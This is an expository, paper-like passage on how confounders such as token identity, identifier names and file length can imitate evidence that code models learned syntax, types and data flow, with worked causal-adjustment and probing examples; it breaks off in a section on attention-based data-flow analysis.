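# Confounding in claims about what syntax and semantics code models have learned

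## What the claims say and how a confounder can imitate learning

A code model is a language model trained mostly or entirely on source code. It reads a program as a sequence of tokens, units of text that are often only fragments of words or names. Most code models predict the next token from the ones before it. Some, like CodeBERT, fill in masked tokens. Each layer of the model computes a vector for every token, called its hidden state, and the last layer's vectors determine the prediction. Programmers use these models to complete, translate, search and repair code.

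Code models usually train on program text without any analysis attached, so it is an open question how much of the programs' structure and meaning they learn. Researchers often claim that a model has learned syntax, types, or the flow of data through a program. Their evidence tends to be indirect, such as a small classifier that recovers the property from hidden states, attention that links the right variables, or accurate predictions. Surface features of code can produce the same results, because common tokens are easy to predict, variable names indicate what the variables hold, and short files are often easier than long ones. In statistics, a confounder is a variable that influences both a supposed cause and the measured outcome, and so creates an association between them.

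### One small program

The properties are easiest to see on an actual program. This one multiplies two whole numbers and caps the result at 100.

```python
def capped_area(width: int, height: int) -> int:
    area = width * height
    if area > 100:
        area = 100
    return area
```

A model will probably read `return` as one token and `capped_area` as several. A parser builds a syntax tree of nested constructs from the same text. The function definition is at the top and contains the parameters and three statements (an assignment, an `if` and a `return`). The `if` contains a comparison and a second assignment.

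A type is the kind of value that an expression holds. The annotations on line 1 declare `width` and `height` to be integers. Nothing declares the type of `area`, but it must also be an integer, because it starts as the product of two integers and line 4 can only replace it with another integer. Data flow is the set of links from where a value is assigned to where it is used. The `area` on line 3 can only get its value from line 2, while the `area` on line 5 may get it from line 2 or line 4, depending on the result of the test. Program state is what the variables hold at a given moment of a run. With inputs 20 and 10, `area` is 200 after line 2 and 100 by line 5. Types, data flow and state are all part of a program's semantics, which is what the program means or does, as opposed to how it is written.

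Someone who had never programmed could guess a fair amount about a program's syntax and semantics from its words. The name `area` suggests a number, and a line that starts with `return` is a return statement. This makes it hard to test what a model has learned, because the model could use the same cues to answer correctly without having learned syntax or semantics.

### Four claims that sound alike

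"The model has learned that `area` is an integer" can mean at least four things, and each takes in the ones above it.

1. The type is decodable. Someone with access to the hidden states can read it off them.
2. The model computed it. The type is there because the layers derived it from the declarations and the multiplication, and they did more than carry the word `area` along.
3. The model uses it. Its predictions would change if that piece of information changed.
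4. The model uses it when surface cues are absent, for instance after someone has renamed `area` to `v7` throughout.

Papers move from one kind of claim to another, usually a stronger one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe this using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. Its rungs are association (does A correlate with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. Decodability is an association and use is an effect of intervention, so no amount of evidence that a property can be decoded from a model shows that the model uses it.

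A tiny example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) makes the gap exact. Let Z be a label that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let the model's final hidden state simply equal Z. A classifier reading that state is right every time. Now let the model's scores for its two possible answers be 0 and Z − 2. The second score is −2 or −1, always below 0, so the model always gives the first answer, whatever Z is. Z is perfectly decodable and the answer never depends on it. (Under the usual conversion of scores to probabilities, the second answer's probability does rise, from about 0.12 to 0.27. So whether a model "uses" something can hang on which output the researcher records.)

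### Probing, attribution, intervention

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the code from a model's hidden states. Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that the model and the probe are trained separately. Researchers first train the model on its own task, then freeze it and train the probe on its hidden states, using labels that the model never needed. High probe accuracy is therefore evidence about the hidden states and the probe, but not about what the model does with the information, which may be what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls "leftover" from earlier processing. Belinkov notes that probes recover significant information even from networks with random weights, so high accuracy is also weak evidence that the model computed the property. Researchers have devised control tasks with random labels to detect probes that merely memorise.

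In *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, an early study of code models, Karmakar and Robbes (2021) trained linear probes to assign tokens to one of 20 kinds of syntax-tree node, where guessing gets 5% right. The probe reached 92.55% on the code model CodeBERTa, and they concluded that the hidden layers encode syntax. On BERT, a model trained only on English text, it reached 89.90%. They found this surprising and suspected that the code models had encoded less than expected. The BERT result also suggests that most of the 92.55% needs no knowledge of Java's grammar, and token identity is the obvious alternative explanation. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, describe the same problem in English. Many words occur almost exclusively in one grammatical category, so a probe can identify the word and get the category as a by-product. Keywords in code are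 tied even more strictly to their grammatical roles. Shen, Bentum and colleagues instead predict the hidden states from word identity and grammatical category together, then drop one of the two and measure how much worse the prediction gets. This separates correlated features, though by their own account the method remains observational.

Attribution scores each input token by its share in a particular prediction. A quick method adds up attention weights, the numbers by which a model mixes information from other tokens into the one it is processing. A more careful method, integrated gradients, moves gradually from a blank input to the real one and adds up how strongly the output responds to each token along the way. *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (2025) uses both and warns that explanations from raw attention can often be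 unreliable. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025) calls attention-based explanations unfaithful. *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* (2023) took models that detect security bugs and compared their highest-scoring tokens with the tokens that make up the bug. The median overlap was between 10% and 20%, which the paper interprets as a sign that the models often relied on spurious features. This interpretation depends on the scores being accurate. If they misrepresent what drives a prediction, neither a low nor a high overlap is strong evidence of what the models rely on.

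Intervention means changing the program or the model's internal state and observing the output. Semantics-preserving renaming changes the program by replacing a name consistently, so that the program behaves as before. Inside the model, activation steering adds a fixed vector to the hidden states, and activation patching copies hidden states from a run on one input into a run on another. Only interventions give direct evidence about what the model uses. Even so, according to Joshi and colleagues, a successful intervention supports the claim that intervening there changes the behaviour under the tested conditions, but does not show that the researcher has found the mechanism.

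### Three ways for a surface cue to get in

Suppose T is the supposed cause, Y is the outcome and Z is a third variable. If Z influences both T and Y (T ← Z → Y), Z is a confounder. If T influences Z and Z influences Y (T → Z → Y), Z is a mediator.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer well enough for a model or probe to score highly using it alone. Unlike confounding, which is a defect in a researcher's comparison, a shortcut is something a classifier has actually learned, though not what the researcher hoped it would learn. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), a simple classifier given only word counts reached F1 scores (which balance missed bugs against false alarms) of 62.2% and 86% on two popular datasets for detecting security bugs. Word counts preserve neither the order of the words nor the data flow.

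Token frequency, names and file length each come in by their own route.

Token frequency is one confounder that can imitate learning. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that natural language models learn frequent tokens earlier in training than rare ones. For a code model, *Perplexed* (2024) reports a rank correlation of about −0.319 between a token's frequency and the model's error on it, but warns that nobody had checked for a causal link. *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) found that a few extreme values can dominate average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, and many of those values may simply reflect rare tokens. So if a model predicts the colon after `if area > 100` better than it predicts `area` after `return`, it may have learned how `if` statements work, or it may just have seen many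 colons. Frequency can also confound probe results. Karmakar and Robbes tested for semantics by having probes separate valid code from code with types misspelled by swapping neighbouring characters. The best model reached 97.20%, but a probe can flag misspellings such as `itn` as rare strings without using any information about types.

A programmer's intention shapes both the structure of the code and the names in it. Someone who wants to calculate an area writes `width * height` and calls the result `area`, and that name reaches the model's hidden states whether or not the model analyses the structure. How heavily models rely on names seems to depend on the task. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, found that scores generally fall as names are removed or made misleading, and *CLARC* (2026) reports sharp losses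 for every code-search model tested once identifiers were anonymised. But *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026), which tests whether models can tell if a program ever stops, found that anonymising names made no difference. *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (2023) found that random renaming did not harm bug detectors, and that their dependence on names appeared only when the researchers designed more targeted changes.

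File length may be the easiest of the three to overlook, because it looks like just a property of the sample. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026) compared hidden states for solutions to the same programming-contest problems in eleven languages, where average length ranged from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the similarity between a language's code and English problem descriptions had a rank correlation of up to 0.96 with the average length of that language's programs. The correlation reached 0.88 in CodeLlama but never exceeded 0.23 in StarEncoder, a model of a different design. They then kept only programs of 200 to 800 characters, which reduced the spread in average length from sixfold to 1.61-fold, and subtracted the average hidden state. After that, Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript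 were closest to English, and Java, C, C++ and Go were farthest. These changes improve the comparison, but Diera and colleagues caution that it describes where languages sit in the model and doesn't establish that the model passes through any of them while generating code.

Plain accuracy also varies with program length. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) asked models whether a program satisfies a stated property. On programs that violate the property, the base model was right 80.8% of the time for programs of up to 25 lines and 30.4% for those of 101 to 200 lines. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* shows a similar decline, but treats length as a proxy for complexity and makes no causal claim for it. That caution is right because the number of lines stands in for several things at once, which also complicates any attempt to "control for length".

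### Adjusting for file length

Suppose a code model predicts tokens more accurately in files that have type annotations, and a researcher concludes that it has learned to use them. T is whether a file is annotated, Y is the model's accuracy, and Z is whether the file is short or long. Suppose also that developers annotate short files more often than long ones, and that models do better on short files. The causal graph then has arrows from Z to T and from Z to Y, and the open question is whether it also has an arrow from T to Y.

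*Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to code models, including in a comparison of buggy and fixed code. It uses a structural causal model, which is a graph plus equations that determine each variable's value from its direct causes and some unmodelled noise. To represent an intervention, written do(t), we fix T at t and delete every arrow that points into T, so length no longer affects which files carry annotations.

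Deleting arrows is easy on paper. With data from files as developers left them, the researcher has to get the same result by calculation, and that is where the back-door idea comes in. A back-door path between T and Y is one that begins with an arrow pointing into T, like T ← Z → Y. Such a path carries association without any effect of T. *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* gives the standard criterion: a set of variables is fit for adjustment if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that T itself influences. When Z passes, the adjustment formula gives the effect of the intervention:

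p(Y | do(t)) = Σ_z p(Y | t, z) p(z)

The ordinary observed distribution looks almost the same:

p(Y | t) = Σ_z p(Y | t, z) p(z | t)

The only difference is the weight at the end. The observed version averages over the lengths that annotated files happen to have, p(z | t), and the adjusted version averages over the lengths of all files, p(z). The average treatment effect (ATE) is then the difference between the adjusted means:

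ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

In an invented example, a model's accuracy is 0.80 on short files and 0.50 on long ones, whether or not they have annotations, so annotations have no effect on it. Short files make up 80% of the annotated files and 20% of the unannotated files. There are as many annotated files as unannotated ones, so half of all files are short.

| | Accuracy, short | Accuracy, long | Share short | Raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy |
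|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated | 0.80 | 0.50 | 80% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Unannotated | 0.80 | 0.50 | 20% | 0.56 | 0.65 |

The raw figure is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.74 for annotated files and 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.56 for unannotated files. With the weights that hold for all files, both figures become 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65, and the ATE is zero. The raw gap of 18 percentage points comes entirely from the difference in weights, though it could be mistaken for good evidence that the model draws on types. A larger sample would not correct this error, because it would only make the estimate of the raw gap more precise.

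The formula relies on three conditions, all assumed in the numbers above, which Bulbulia (2024) lists in *Methods in causal inference. Part 1*. Consistency requires that "annotated" means the same treatment, or nearly the same, in every file. Positivity requires both annotated and unannotated files at every length, because if no long file had annotations, there would be no accuracy figure for annotated long files. Exchangeability requires that, among files of equal length, the two groups don't differ in any other way that affects accuracy. This condition is the hardest to meet, because careful teams may both annotate their code and choose better names, and adjusting for length doesn't remove that difference. Palacio and colleagues therefore start from a long list of candidate confounders, including lines of code, the number of loops, returns and string literals, and the count of unique words.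 Random assignment removes this problem entirely, since a coin toss has no causes in common with accuracy, and code is one of the few subjects of study that researchers can often edit at will.

### When length is a mediator

In practice, annotation itself lengthens the file. Suppose a researcher takes a collection in which 80% of the files are short and adds annotations to a random half of them. The extra text pushes three quarters of the short files in that half over the limit, so only 20% of the annotated files are still short. Accuracy depends on length as before. It is 0.56 on the annotated files and 0.74 on the untouched ones.

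Annotation lowered the score by 18 points, and because it was randomly assigned, this effect is real. Yet a researcher who adjusts for length out of habit will compare short with short and long with long, find no difference in either group, and report an ATE of zero. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) describes this mistake as blocking "the very effect we want to estimate". *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) confirms that when the entire effect runs through one mediator, the adjusted estimate is exactly null.

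The same error can also reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose annotations also help directly, by 10 points at any given length. Annotated files now score 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.66 against 0.74, a total effect of −8 points, but the length-adjusted comparison gives +10. Smit and colleagues show a milder version with simulated data on education and breast cancer, where adjusting for smoking, a mediator, changed the difference in risk from 2 percentage points to 13. A researcher interested in types may well want the direct effect, which excludes the effect of longer files, and under further assumptions +10 is a good estimate of it. But +10 is a bad estimate of the total effect of annotating files on accuracy, so researchers have to decide which effect they want to estimate before they choose controls.

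The data in this example cannot show whether length is a confounder or a mediator. In the table above, accuracy is unrelated to annotation once length is fixed, and both T ← Z → Y and T → Z → Y imply that pattern. Annotation has no effect under the first graph and an effect of 18 points under the second. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) works out the permissible controls separately for each candidate graph, since a variable that one graph requires can be forbidden in another. Choosing between the graphs requires knowledge of how the files came about. For annotations, length is probably both a confounder and a mediator, because small files are more likely to be annotated and annotations make files longer. One solution is to measure each file's length without its annotations, which keeps the part of length that could have influenced the decision to annotate and discards the part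 that resulted from it.

### Clean comparisons with the wrong conclusion

The comparison in the experiment with random annotation is clean, and the loss of 18 points is correct. But in the first version of the example, where annotations have no direct effect, a paper would be wrong to conclude from this loss that type annotations confuse the model or that the model has failed to learn types. Comments of the same length would have done the same harm.

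Misinterpreting a clean comparison is a different problem from confounding and needs a different remedy. In a confounded comparison the estimate is wrong, and it would change if the researcher assigned the treatment at random. Adjustment can fix it, given the right causal graph. Randomising would not change the estimate from a clean comparison, and adjusting for a few covariates does not show what the effect means. A second experiment helps if the two explanations predict different results. Here that would mean padding the other half of the files with neutral text of equal length.

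Renaming variables can lead to the same mistake. Changing `area` to `v7` in the five-line program doesn't affect its behaviour, so any drop in accuracy is an effect of the change. But the change removes a helpful word, introduces a rarer string and perhaps alters the number of tokens, and we can't tell from the drop alone which of these caused it. The drop doesn't show that the model ignores data flow either, since a model that used both names and data flow would also do worse after losing the names.

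Confounding also affects work on hidden states. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) write that "Validation is not identification." They argue that a patching result singles out a mechanism only if the patched components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate a dormant parallel pathway, and the recorded output reflects the property of interest. None of the ten interpretability papers they examined, a small hand-picked sample, had a section stating such assumptions. In one of the ten, researchers patched what seemed to be the right direction in a model's hidden states and got the expected change in behaviour. They then activated an orthogonal direction in the same subspace and got the same change. The first experiment was an accurate measurement, but on its own it gave no good grounds for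 naming that direction as the cause.

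## Syntax trees read from hidden states

Probing studies of syntax try to recover all or part of a program's syntax tree from a code model's hidden states. The reasoning is that the tree could hardly be there unless the model had learned some syntax.

These studies follow much the same procedure. Researchers run thousands of programs through the frozen model and store each token's hidden state at every layer. They parse the same programs with an ordinary parser and use the tree to label each token or pair of tokens. In `area = width * height`, for instance, `width` belongs to a multiplication (its node type), sits two levels below the assignment (its depth), and is two steps through the tree from `height` (their tree distance). The researchers then train a probe to predict one of these labels from the hidden states and test it on other programs. Repeating this at every layer shows at which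 layer the label is easiest to recover.

### From node types to whole trees

When Karmakar and Robbes sorted Java tokens into 20 node types, English-only BERT came within three points of the best code model. GraphCodeBERT, whose training included data flow, scored lowest, at 85.50%. BERT's accuracy also stayed fairly level across layers, which Karmakar and Robbes found mildly reassuring because it suggested that BERT has no specific knowledge of code. But we'd also expect level accuracy if the probe mainly identified the token, because every layer retains the token's identity to some degree.

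*AST-Probe* (Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado, 2022) tries to recover the whole tree. It first converts the tree to a binary tree and records, for each gap between neighbouring tokens, the height of the lowest node that covers both tokens. In `a * b + c` the heights at the four gaps are 2, 1, 3 and 1. The largest is between `b` and `+`, so the first split is into `a * b` and `+ c`, and the same rule then splits each part. Two more lists hold the node labels. The probe uses a matrix B to project each 768-dimensional hidden state h onto at most a few hundred dimensions (128 in the main experiments). It learns B so that the squared distances ‖Bhᵢ₋₁ − Bhᵢ‖² rank the gaps in the same order as the true heights.

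They trained on 20,000 programs per language and scored the predicted trees by F1, counting a node as correct only if its label, first token and last token were all right. These are the scores at each model's best layer:

| Source of the hidden states | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's token embeddings, no layers | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| CodeBERT with random layers | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
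| RoBERTa, trained on English text | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

All the trained models peaked in their middle layers. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado conclude that the models contain a "syntactic subspace" of 64 to 128 dimensions that encodes the tree. The trained models beat the random ones by a wide margin. But RoBERTa, which wasn't trained on code, gets about four fifths of CodeBERT's gain over random layers, so most of CodeBERT's gain can't be evidence that it learned Python's grammar in particular. That gain may come from a general ability to relate a token to its surroundings, which models can also learn from prose.

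*DeepCodeProbe* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024) adapted the method to small non-transformer models that take syntax trees or similar graphs as input. One of these models, AST-NN, detects duplicated code. When the probe had to recover each node's position, children and label from AST-NN, it was right only 8 to 9% of the time on all three, and the paper concludes that AST-NN can't represent the language's syntax. But when the probe only had to predict whether a node has children, its accuracy was 99.17% for C and 97.50% for Java.

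Both numbers are hard to interpret because the result tables include no chance or majority baseline. If nearly every node in the sample had children, a probe could reach 97% by always answering that a node has children. The 8% may reflect the probing set-up more than anything AST-NN failed to learn, since AST-NN receives the tree as input and it would be odd for three such different targets to be equally hard to recover.

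### Declarations in three languages

If a model represents a programming concept independently of any one language's syntax, a probe trained on Python should also work on Java. *Beyond Syntax* (North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, International Conference on Software Engineering, 2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B. The abstract mentions variable declaration and function scope, but the results cover only the types of declared variables, and the paper leaves scope to future work.

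They generated programs in Python, Java and Go and looked for attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) that always attend most strongly from a variable's name to its declared type. Each model had some heads that did this in all three languages. They then trained probes to predict the type from the hidden state at the variable's name. The probes scored between 0.72 and 1.00 on languages they hadn't been trained on. Disabling the heads cut the accuracy of Llama's Python probe on Python from 1.00 to 0.55, but Pythia's Java probe still scored 0.98 on Java.

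North and colleagues take this as evidence that the model represents types independently of the programming language. A simpler explanation is that the heads copy the type word. `int` is spelled the same in Python, Java and Go, so a probe that detects a copied `int` would transfer between them whether or not the model has a concept of an integer. Disabling the heads shows that they supply what the probe uses, but not whether that is a copied word or an abstract type. Disabling them may also produce hidden states unlike any the probe was trained on, and the paper doesn't report what happens when other heads are disabled instead. Variables without a declared type, like `area` in the five-line program, would make a better test.

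### What a lookup table would score

The simplest rival to a learned grammar is a table that lists each token's most common label and always answers with it. It does best on keywords and brackets, which often have only one possible label. Here is an invented sample of 1,000 tokens:

| Token | Count | True node types | Lookup gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 100 | return statement 100 | 100 |
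| `if` | 100 | if statement 90, conditional expression 10 | 90 |
| `=` | 200 | assignment 150, keyword argument 50 | 150 |
| `(` | 300 | call 220, parameter list 50, grouping 30 | 220 |
| `data` | 300 | assignment 120, call 100, comparison 80 | 120 |

Always guessing "call", the most common label overall, gets 32% right, and the lookup table gets 68%. A probe that scores 92% beats the guess by 60 points but the table by only 24. Accuracy on just the 320 tokens that the table gets wrong is even more informative. Suppose the probe is right on 670 of the 680 tokens that the table gets right and 250 of the 320 that it gets wrong. Its accuracy where context matters is then 78%, which is the number to report as evidence of syntax. Karmakar and Robbes didn't report a lookup baseline.

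Even the 78% might come from a slightly larger lookup table. An `if` at the start of a line usually begins a statement, and a `(` two tokens after `def` opens a parameter list. The first row of the *AST-Probe* results gives some idea of how much syntax lookup can recover. Token embeddings contain a token's identity and position but nothing about its context, and the probe compares neighbours, so 0.36 in Python is roughly what it can get from pairs of adjacent tokens. An unconstrained lookup table could do better, since its answers wouldn't have to be distances in 128 dimensions. Still, lookup probably can't account for most of the large gap between 0.36 and 0.75.

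A token's spelling is a confounder because it influences both the token's hidden state and its node type. Adjusting for spelling means comparing only tokens that are spelled the same. This requires node types to vary among those tokens, a condition called positivity. The sample meets it for `data`, which has three possible node types, but not for `return`, which has only one. More examples of `return` therefore cannot show whether the model's hidden states encode the node type or only the spelling.

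### Position and program length

Tokens that are close together in the text also tend to be close in the tree. The five tokens of `area = width * height` form ten pairs. Four pairs are two steps apart in the tree, and six are three steps apart. Someone who knows no grammar could answer "two" for adjacent tokens and "three" for all others and get eight pairs right, missing only `=` with `width` and `width` with `height`.

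*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) found this bias in English, where probes linked two words more readily the closer together they were. A distance of just three words between subject and verb cut accuracy by 0.4. For code, *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026) argues that distance in the tree needn't match distance in the text, and gives examples of linked variables 1,099 and 1,486 tokens apart. Such pairs make good tests, but an average over all pairs would still reward a probe that simply links nearby words, so a study should break its scores down by both tree distance and text distance.

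A probe can also usually infer depth in the syntax tree from indentation. That is arguably fair in Python, where indentation is part of the grammar. In Java indentation is only a convention, so a researcher can remove it without changing what the program does.

Program length matters mainly when the label describes a whole program. Karmakar and Robbes could predict which of five length bands a program fell into with 68 to 76% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. A probe can therefore use length to predict anything that varies with it. Suppose 40 of 50 long programs contain nested loops and only 10 of 50 short ones do. A probe that labels every long program "nested" and every short one "not nested" is right 80% of the time, so the baseline is 80%, even though only half the programs have nested loops.

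*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses two checks on prompt length that syntax studies could borrow. Its probe predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests, and is measured by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. The first check compares the probe's AUC of 0.881 with the 0.657 obtained from prompt length alone. The second trains a version of the probe after subtracting from each dimension of the hidden state the part that is a linear function of prompt length, though any nonlinear relationship with length would remain.

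### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. Each word in the vocabulary is given a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

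"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes for 45 parts of speech on ELMo, an English language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could also memorise most of the control task's labels.

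The code version of the control task would give `return`, `(` and each identifier a random node type. A lookup table on the invented sample would score 68% on the real task and 100% on the control, for a selectivity of −32. Low selectivity is therefore a useful warning. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* overstates what high selectivity shows when it concludes that the hidden states genuinely encode the property. Embeddings already group similar tokens, so a probe might label `+`, `-` and `*` correctly with one simple rule, while the control task makes it memorise a separate random label for each. That probe would be selective without using context. Hewitt and Liang got a selectivity of 20.6 from a network whose context layers had never been trained.

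A control task that assigns random labels by word also doesn't control for position or length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes chains of reasoning, adapts the control task to position in two ways. One control gives all hidden states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can beat it only by distinguishing those states. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat this second control. Researchers could similarly shuffle node types among tokens with the same spelling, or labels among programs of similar length.

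*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that only the probe can have learned a task with random labels. The paper's prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a random part-of-speech task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, which would make it the least selective method in the paper. Another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite. The assumption is wrong because the hidden states contain the word's identity and may make it easy or hard to recover, so selectivity depends partly on the model.

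### Untrained models, small probes and description length

Comparing a trained model with an untrained one controls for what a probe can get from the architecture and the input alone, but the remaining difference includes everything that training adds, whether or not it is syntax. The comparison can also understate what training adds, because untrained networks preserve word identity very well. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, part-of-speech probes reached 96.3% accuracy on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. This suggests that the probe on ELMo relied less on recognising words.

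Limiting the size of the probe reduces how much grammar it can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang cut their probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 and lost only 0.1 points of accuracy, while selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, mostly didn't help. But a small probe can still memorise the labels of a few dozen keywords, and it may miss information that isn't stored linearly.

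Description-length probing asks how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. With K equally common labels, each costs log₂ K bits at first, or about 4.3 bits for 20 node types. After a first batch of n₁ labels, sender and receiver both train the same probe on it. A later label to which the probe gives probability p then costs only −log₂ p bits, and they retrain the probe after every batch. The total is

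L = n₁ log₂ K + Σ −log₂ p(label | hidden state)

where the sum runs over all labels after the first batch. Two probes can end with the same accuracy and very different totals if one needed 100 examples and the other 5,000. The method therefore penalises a probe for learning the task slowly, and nobody has to decide in advance how large it may be. But it doesn't remove the lookup problem, since the labels of common keywords take few examples to learn and so cost few bits.

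Karmakar and Robbes did a similar but rougher comparison by training probes on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples. On misspelled types, GraphCodeBERT with 100 examples beat BERT with 10,000. The code models showed no such advantage on node types, which is further reason to doubt that the node-type probe measured much learning from code.

### Newer probes and the order of the layers

Studies disagree about which layers hold syntax, and token lookup may be part of the reason. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, trained linear probes for node type on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and then recovered. They infer that the early layers parse the surface of the code and the middle layers hold more abstract concepts. *AST-Probe* instead found that syntax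 peaked in the middle layers.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models*, also located syntax mainly in the middle layers. Their probe had to decide whether a syntax tree belonged to a given program, and they deleted the tokens from the tree so that the probe couldn't rely on shared words. Performance therefore peaks in the middle layers on the tasks that need relations between tokens, and near the input on the task where a token's own identity helps most. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in ELMo, where the first layer gave higher accuracy and the second gave higher selectivity. However, the code studies used very different models, so attributing this difference to the tasks remains a guess until someone runs both kinds of task, with a lookup baseline, on the same model.

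*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026), the most carefully controlled recent study, goes slightly beyond syntax. It probes five language models for the role a variable plays, such as keeping a running total or holding the best value so far. It pairs each variable that has the role with a similar one that lacks it, and compares the probes with classifiers given only the variable's name or only the text of the preceding code. The probes beat both classifiers for every role and model, sometimes narrowly. For variables that hold the best value so far, average precision was 0.95 for the probes and 0.90 for the classifier given the preceding code, where chance is 0.50.

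They also edited programs to remove the role but keep the name. The probes ranked the original above the edited version 81–88% of the time, compared with 75% for the text classifier and 50% for the name. This is good evidence that the hidden states respond to structure that the text classifier misses. But with their usual thresholds, the probes still assigned the role to 68–71% of the edited variables, so the ranking result alone would make them look much more reliable than they are.

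### The case for probing

Defenders of probing can accept these biases and still argue that probes detect syntax. In English, Diego-Simón and colleagues found that probes recovered syntactic links far more accurately than their baselines did, despite the bias towards nearby words. How predictable a word was made little difference, which is evidence against token frequency as the explanation, at least in that study. The *AST-Probe* results support a similar defence for code. The same probe, with the same training data, did twice as well on trained layers as on random ones, so the probe alone can't explain its accuracy on the trained layers.

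A lookup table contains some grammar. A parser also uses the word `return` to recognise a return statement, so a model that has learned this connection has learned something about syntax. But that is much less than learning how statements nest, and the accuracy of a node-type probe doesn't show which of the two the model has learned.

No set of controls can completely settle whether a model has learned syntax. A parser computes the tree from the text alone, so if the hidden states preserve the text, a powerful enough probe can recover the tree from them. Hewitt and Liang make this point about any lossless representation. Adjusting for the token, then its neighbours, then its position moves towards adjusting for the whole text, and once the whole text is fixed, the label no longer varies. Probing can estimate how much of the parsing the model has already done, and comparing the model with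 random and English-only models is more useful for this than any single accuracy.

Reading a syntax tree from a model's hidden states doesn't show that the model uses it, and interventions on syntax have so far given inconsistent results. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) tried to switch ten code models from Python to the syntax of Rust, C# or PHP. Activation patching made a Python prompt favour the target syntax in 2 of 45 settings, and steering changed the most likely next token in 9 of 45. When they replaced their aligned prompts with matching functions from another dataset, the measured effect fell from about 1.6 to about 0.01 on the same models.

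## Attention and hidden states as evidence of data flow

Someone who reads `return area` at the end of the five-line program has to look back to find where `area` got its value. Attention does something similar inside a model, where each head has its own weight for every pair of tokens. Researchers therefore check whether large weights fall on pairs of tokens that are linked in the program's syntax tree or by data flow. Others train probes to recognise data-flow links from the hidden states of two tokens. Both kinds of study have found plenty of links. But a variable usually has the same spelling where a program assigns it and where it uses it, so a model that only matched names would find many of these links too.

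### From attention weights to links

Attention weights vary continuously, while two tokens in a program are either linked or not. Researchers therefore pick a threshold θ, treat two tokens as linked if the weight α between them exceeds θ, and count how many of these links also occur in the program. If f(i, j) is 1 for tokens that the program links and 0 for all others, a head's precision is

precision = Σ f(i, j) · 1[αᵢⱼ > θ] / Σ 1[αᵢⱼ > θ]

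where 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Recall has the same numerator, but divides it by the number of links in the program.

The value of `area` in `return area` can come from line 2 or line 4. Suppose a head's attention weights from this `area` are 0.35 to `return`, 0.25 to the `area` assigned on line 4, 0.20 to the one assigned on line 2 and 0.10 to `>`, with the last 0.10 spread thinly over the other tokens. With θ = 0.3, only the link to `return` remains, and the head appears to have missed the data flow completely. With θ = 0.05, four links remain and two are correct, so precision is 50% and recall is 100%.

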